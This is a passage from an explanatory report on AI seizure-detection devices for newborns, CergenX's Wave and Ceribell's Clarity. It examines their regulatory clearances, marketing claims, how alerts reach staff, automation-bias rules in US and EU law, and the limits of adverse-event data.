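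University College Cork's announcement gives no accuracy figures. A feasibility study finished in 2025, and the research centre says a study at several hospitals began only in autumn 2026. European hospitals can therefore buy Wave before that study's results are available.

Wave does not yet have US clearance; in September, CergenX was still working towards it. The Irish Times' *Cork medtech Cergenx secures FDA support for neonatal brain injury device* reported that the FDA had given Wave Breakthrough Device Designation, which brings more contact with the agency and a faster review but does not establish that the device works. CergenX planned to apply in 2026 through the De Novo route, which is for devices with no equivalent on sale.

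The research centre ultimately wants every newborn to have a Wave test, like the heel-prick blood test. Abnormal results would then be wrong more often, because a smaller share of the babies tested would have abnormal brain activity. For example, if Wave had 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, an abnormal result would be right 75% of the time when a quarter of the babies tested have abnormal brain activity, but less than 3% of the time when three in every 1,000 do. Accuracy in babies already thought to be at risk would therefore be a poor guide to accuracy in screening healthy ones.

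Another Irish company may soon offer a device closer to a seizure alarm, a pocket-sized monitor that uses AI to detect seizures in newborns (Inside INdiana Business, *Med-tech company in Fort Wayne nears launch of brain monitor device*, 2026).

### Advertised to units without EEG readers

Ceribell's public claims go further than its clearance. In a press release, Ceribell (2025) promoted Clarity as enabling "rapid bedside detection, diagnosis, and treatment" of seizures with no visible signs, and said the system detects them "in real time". Under the FDA's wording, the software does not make a diagnosis, and its detections may be delayed by several minutes. Ceribell could fairly reply that it meant the whole system, which sends the EEG to a website where a neurologist can read it and make the diagnosis. But Ceribell also says in the release that many newborn units cannot provide timely EEG,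 and it does not explain who would read the recordings for them.

PedsMrkt, a site that markets products for children's care, makes a stronger claim. It tells hospitals that Clarity can be used to "quickly rule out seizures or triage suspected activity at the bedside". Using it for triage is defensible, since an alert is a good reason to ask for a review, but using it to rule out seizures is not. Ceribell's *EEG Recorder Operator Manual* (2026) warns that a recording with no detection may still contain seizures, and instructs users "Do not rely solely on the Seizure Detection output". PedsMrkt does add, at the foot of its page, that the device cannot replace EEG review by a qualified clinician.

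Ceribell has a financial interest in reaching these units. MedTech Dive reports that the company's executives expect newborns and children to add $400 million to a potential market of $2 billion.

Wave's promoters, by contrast, present the lack of an EEG reader as the reason to buy it. University College Cork says Wave provides "expert-level EEG assessment" without specialist interpretation, but also calls it a tool to support clinical decisions. A doctor can combine Wave's result with the baby's blood tests, breathing and alertness, but none of these would show that the result was wrong.

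At least one early user of Ceribell's newborn headcap already had EEG expertise. Montefiore Einstein's *Jack D. Weiler Hospital, Einstein Campus, NICU Expands Neonatal Seizure Care* describes a New York unit at the highest level of newborn care, with neonatal neurologists and several years of continuous EEG. It lacked technicians available at all hours to attach electrodes, a problem the headcap solves. Good results at this unit would not show that Clarity is safe in a small hospital, which may also have nobody to read the recording.

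### Who checks an alert, and how soon?

An expert can read the EEG from Ceribell's system anywhere with an internet connection. A hospital could use its own neurologists, a larger hospital's, or a commercial service. PedsMrkt says that Ceribell arranges "on-demand" readings through outside companies, but only in some states, and gives no response time. Each Ceribell recording is labeled "Needs Review" on the website until someone marks it as reviewed, but somebody still has to be responsible for doing the review.

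Hospitals also need to check who receives the alerts. The manual describes a pop-up and sound on the bedside recorder when seizures reach 90% (four and a half minutes) of a five-minute period. Users can choose to receive other alerts by phone or email. The baby in the earlier example, who has a one-minute seizure every five minutes, would reach the 10% level, and a neurologist might get a message, but the bedside pop-up would never appear. The nurse could see the seizures only by opening the seizure burden screen.

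Ordinary settings can also stop an alert from reaching staff. Staff can mute the sound, and alerts on a user's phone can switch off automatically after a set time, such as 12 hours. The seizure burden updates only while the recorder is connected to WiFi. A nurse who hears no alert therefore cannot be sure that the software has checked the last hour of EEG and found no seizures.

Ceribell handles loose electrodes better. The recorder shows each electrode's connection in green, yellow or red and displays a warning when one is poor, so a nurse can fix it without reading the EEG. Staff used to traffic-light colours for seizures could misunderstand green, which here means only that the electrode is working. The recorder can play adult EEG as sound, but not recordings from the newborn headcap.

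Suppose a hospital wants to treat confirmed seizures within an hour of their start. If the alert takes five minutes to arrive and staff need 15 minutes to prepare a drug, the person reading the EEG has 40 minutes to confirm the seizure. A service that answers the next morning would be too late to help staff decide whether to start treatment, though it would help them decide whether to continue it.

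While they wait, staff can check the baby's breathing and circulation, measure blood sugar and salts, fix any bad electrode, and note whether someone was handling the baby, all without interpreting the trace. Low blood sugar needs correcting whether or not the alert is right. An alert alone should not normally lead to an anti-seizure drug. If nobody can review the EEG in time, the team should call the regional centre to discuss treatment or transfer.

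A hospital that used the alerts without an EEG reader would be in a weak position. On its safety page, Ceribell warns that use outside the cleared indications may count as "off-label" and that the company does not support it. Ceribell therefore leaves such hospitals with much of the responsibility for how they use the product, although it benefits from sales to them.

The American Clinical Neurophysiology Society prefers continuous EEG when staff suspect seizures, but this recommendation is conditional, meaning that the right choice may depend on circumstances. Ceribell quotes a second conditional recommendation, to monitor at-risk newborns even when they show no visible seizures. Following it would mean recording many more babies and checking more alerts. Neither recommendation covers what to do when a detector sounds and nobody can read the EEG.

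The World Health Organization's 2011 guidelines on newborn seizures advise confirming visible seizures by EEG where it is available. They also advise treating visible seizures that last more than three minutes or keep recurring, so a hospital without EEG can still treat a baby who is clearly convulsing. In specialised units with EEG, they advise treating seizures that appear only on the recording. The guidelines do not cover a hospital that can record an EEG but not interpret it. The safest reading is that a Clarity alert alone does not confirm a seizure in such a hospital.

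Neonatologists who read aEEG could do a first check of the alerts themselves. On 30 September, Ceribell (2026) announced US clearance for aEEG and other trend displays, and Innolitics' *Ceribell Monitor* records that a new bedside monitor for all ages was cleared in June. But short or local seizures often do not show on an aEEG, so a doctor who dismissed every alert that the aEEG did not support would dismiss some correct ones.

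### The rules on over-trust

US law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. To qualify, the software must let health professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not have to rely mainly on them. The exemption does not cover software that analyses a signal from a device such as an EEG recorder, so seizure detectors remain regulated even if they show clearly how they reached a result. In its 2022 guidance on the exemption, the FDA warned about automation bias, particularly when clinicians have to decide quickly.

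Although the exemption does not apply here, the reasoning behind it is still relevant. Lawmakers relaxed the rules only where users can check the advice. A nurse who sees an alert but cannot read the EEG has to rely mainly on the software, a situation the law regulates more strictly.

The EU's medical device regulation addresses the same problem by requiring manufacturers to reduce the risk of user error through design, taking account of the intended users' knowledge, training and working conditions. Wave's intended users include staff with no EEG training, so CergenX should have considered how they might misread a binary result. An independent certifier, called a notified body, must also assess software that informs diagnosis or treatment. However, the regulation requires a public summary of clinical performance only for implants and devices in the highest risk class. A hospital may therefore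 find it harder to look up the evidence for a European product than for Clarity.

The EU's AI Act is more explicit. It classes AI as high-risk if it is a medical device that needs a notified body's assessment. Article 14 requires makers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can interpret the output correctly, disregard it when necessary, and stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, which the Act calls automation bias. Hospitals must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

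None of these duties yet applied to seizure detectors in December 2026. The Act, passed in 2024, set August 2027 as the starting date for medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay to as late as August 2028.

It is also unclear how much the duties would help a nurse who cannot read an EEG. From a warning about automation bias, she would learn that the output may be wrong, but not when. The competence requirement could matter more. A hospital would need access to someone who can read an EEG if regulators interpret competence as the ability to judge the output, but little would change if they accept an hour's training on the tablet.

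### Why few incident reports prove little

The FDA's database lists 33 adverse-event reports from 2022 to 2025 for this category of EEG software, which includes products for all ages. Most of the 39 problems listed were physical, such as cracks, breaks and parts that moved unexpectedly, probably because some companies sell the software together with equipment. Three concerned software. The patient had no symptoms in 27 reports, and one report involved a cardiac arrest, though a report does not establish that the device caused it. The database also lists one recall, by Natus Neurology in 2022.

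None of the problem categories is a missed seizure or an unneeded drug, but this is weak reassurance. The reports barely overlap with the use of Clarity in newborns, because the FDA cleared that use in late November 2025 and Ceribell expected general sales to begin in early 2026. The database also does not show how many patients used the products, so the 33 reports cannot be converted into a rate.

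More importantly, somebody has to notice an error before reporting it. Suppose a hospital with no EEG reader monitors 300 babies in a year, 100 of whom have seizures, and the detector misses every seizure in five of those 100. Most of the missed seizures would have no visible signs, so staff would record the five babies as seizure-free and report nothing. If a false alert led to phenobarbital, the notes would appear to show that treatment had stopped a seizure.

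Even staff who discover a missed seizure might not report it, because a detector with a published sensitivity of 91% is expected to miss some seizures and a miss can look like normal performance. Physical damage, such as a cracked casing, is much easier to recognise as something to report.

The hospitals with the fewest staff who can read EEG may therefore file the fewest reports, even if the most errors occur there. A hospital would learn far more about its detector by having an expert review a random sample of recordings, including those that never triggered an alert, than by consulting the FDA's database.
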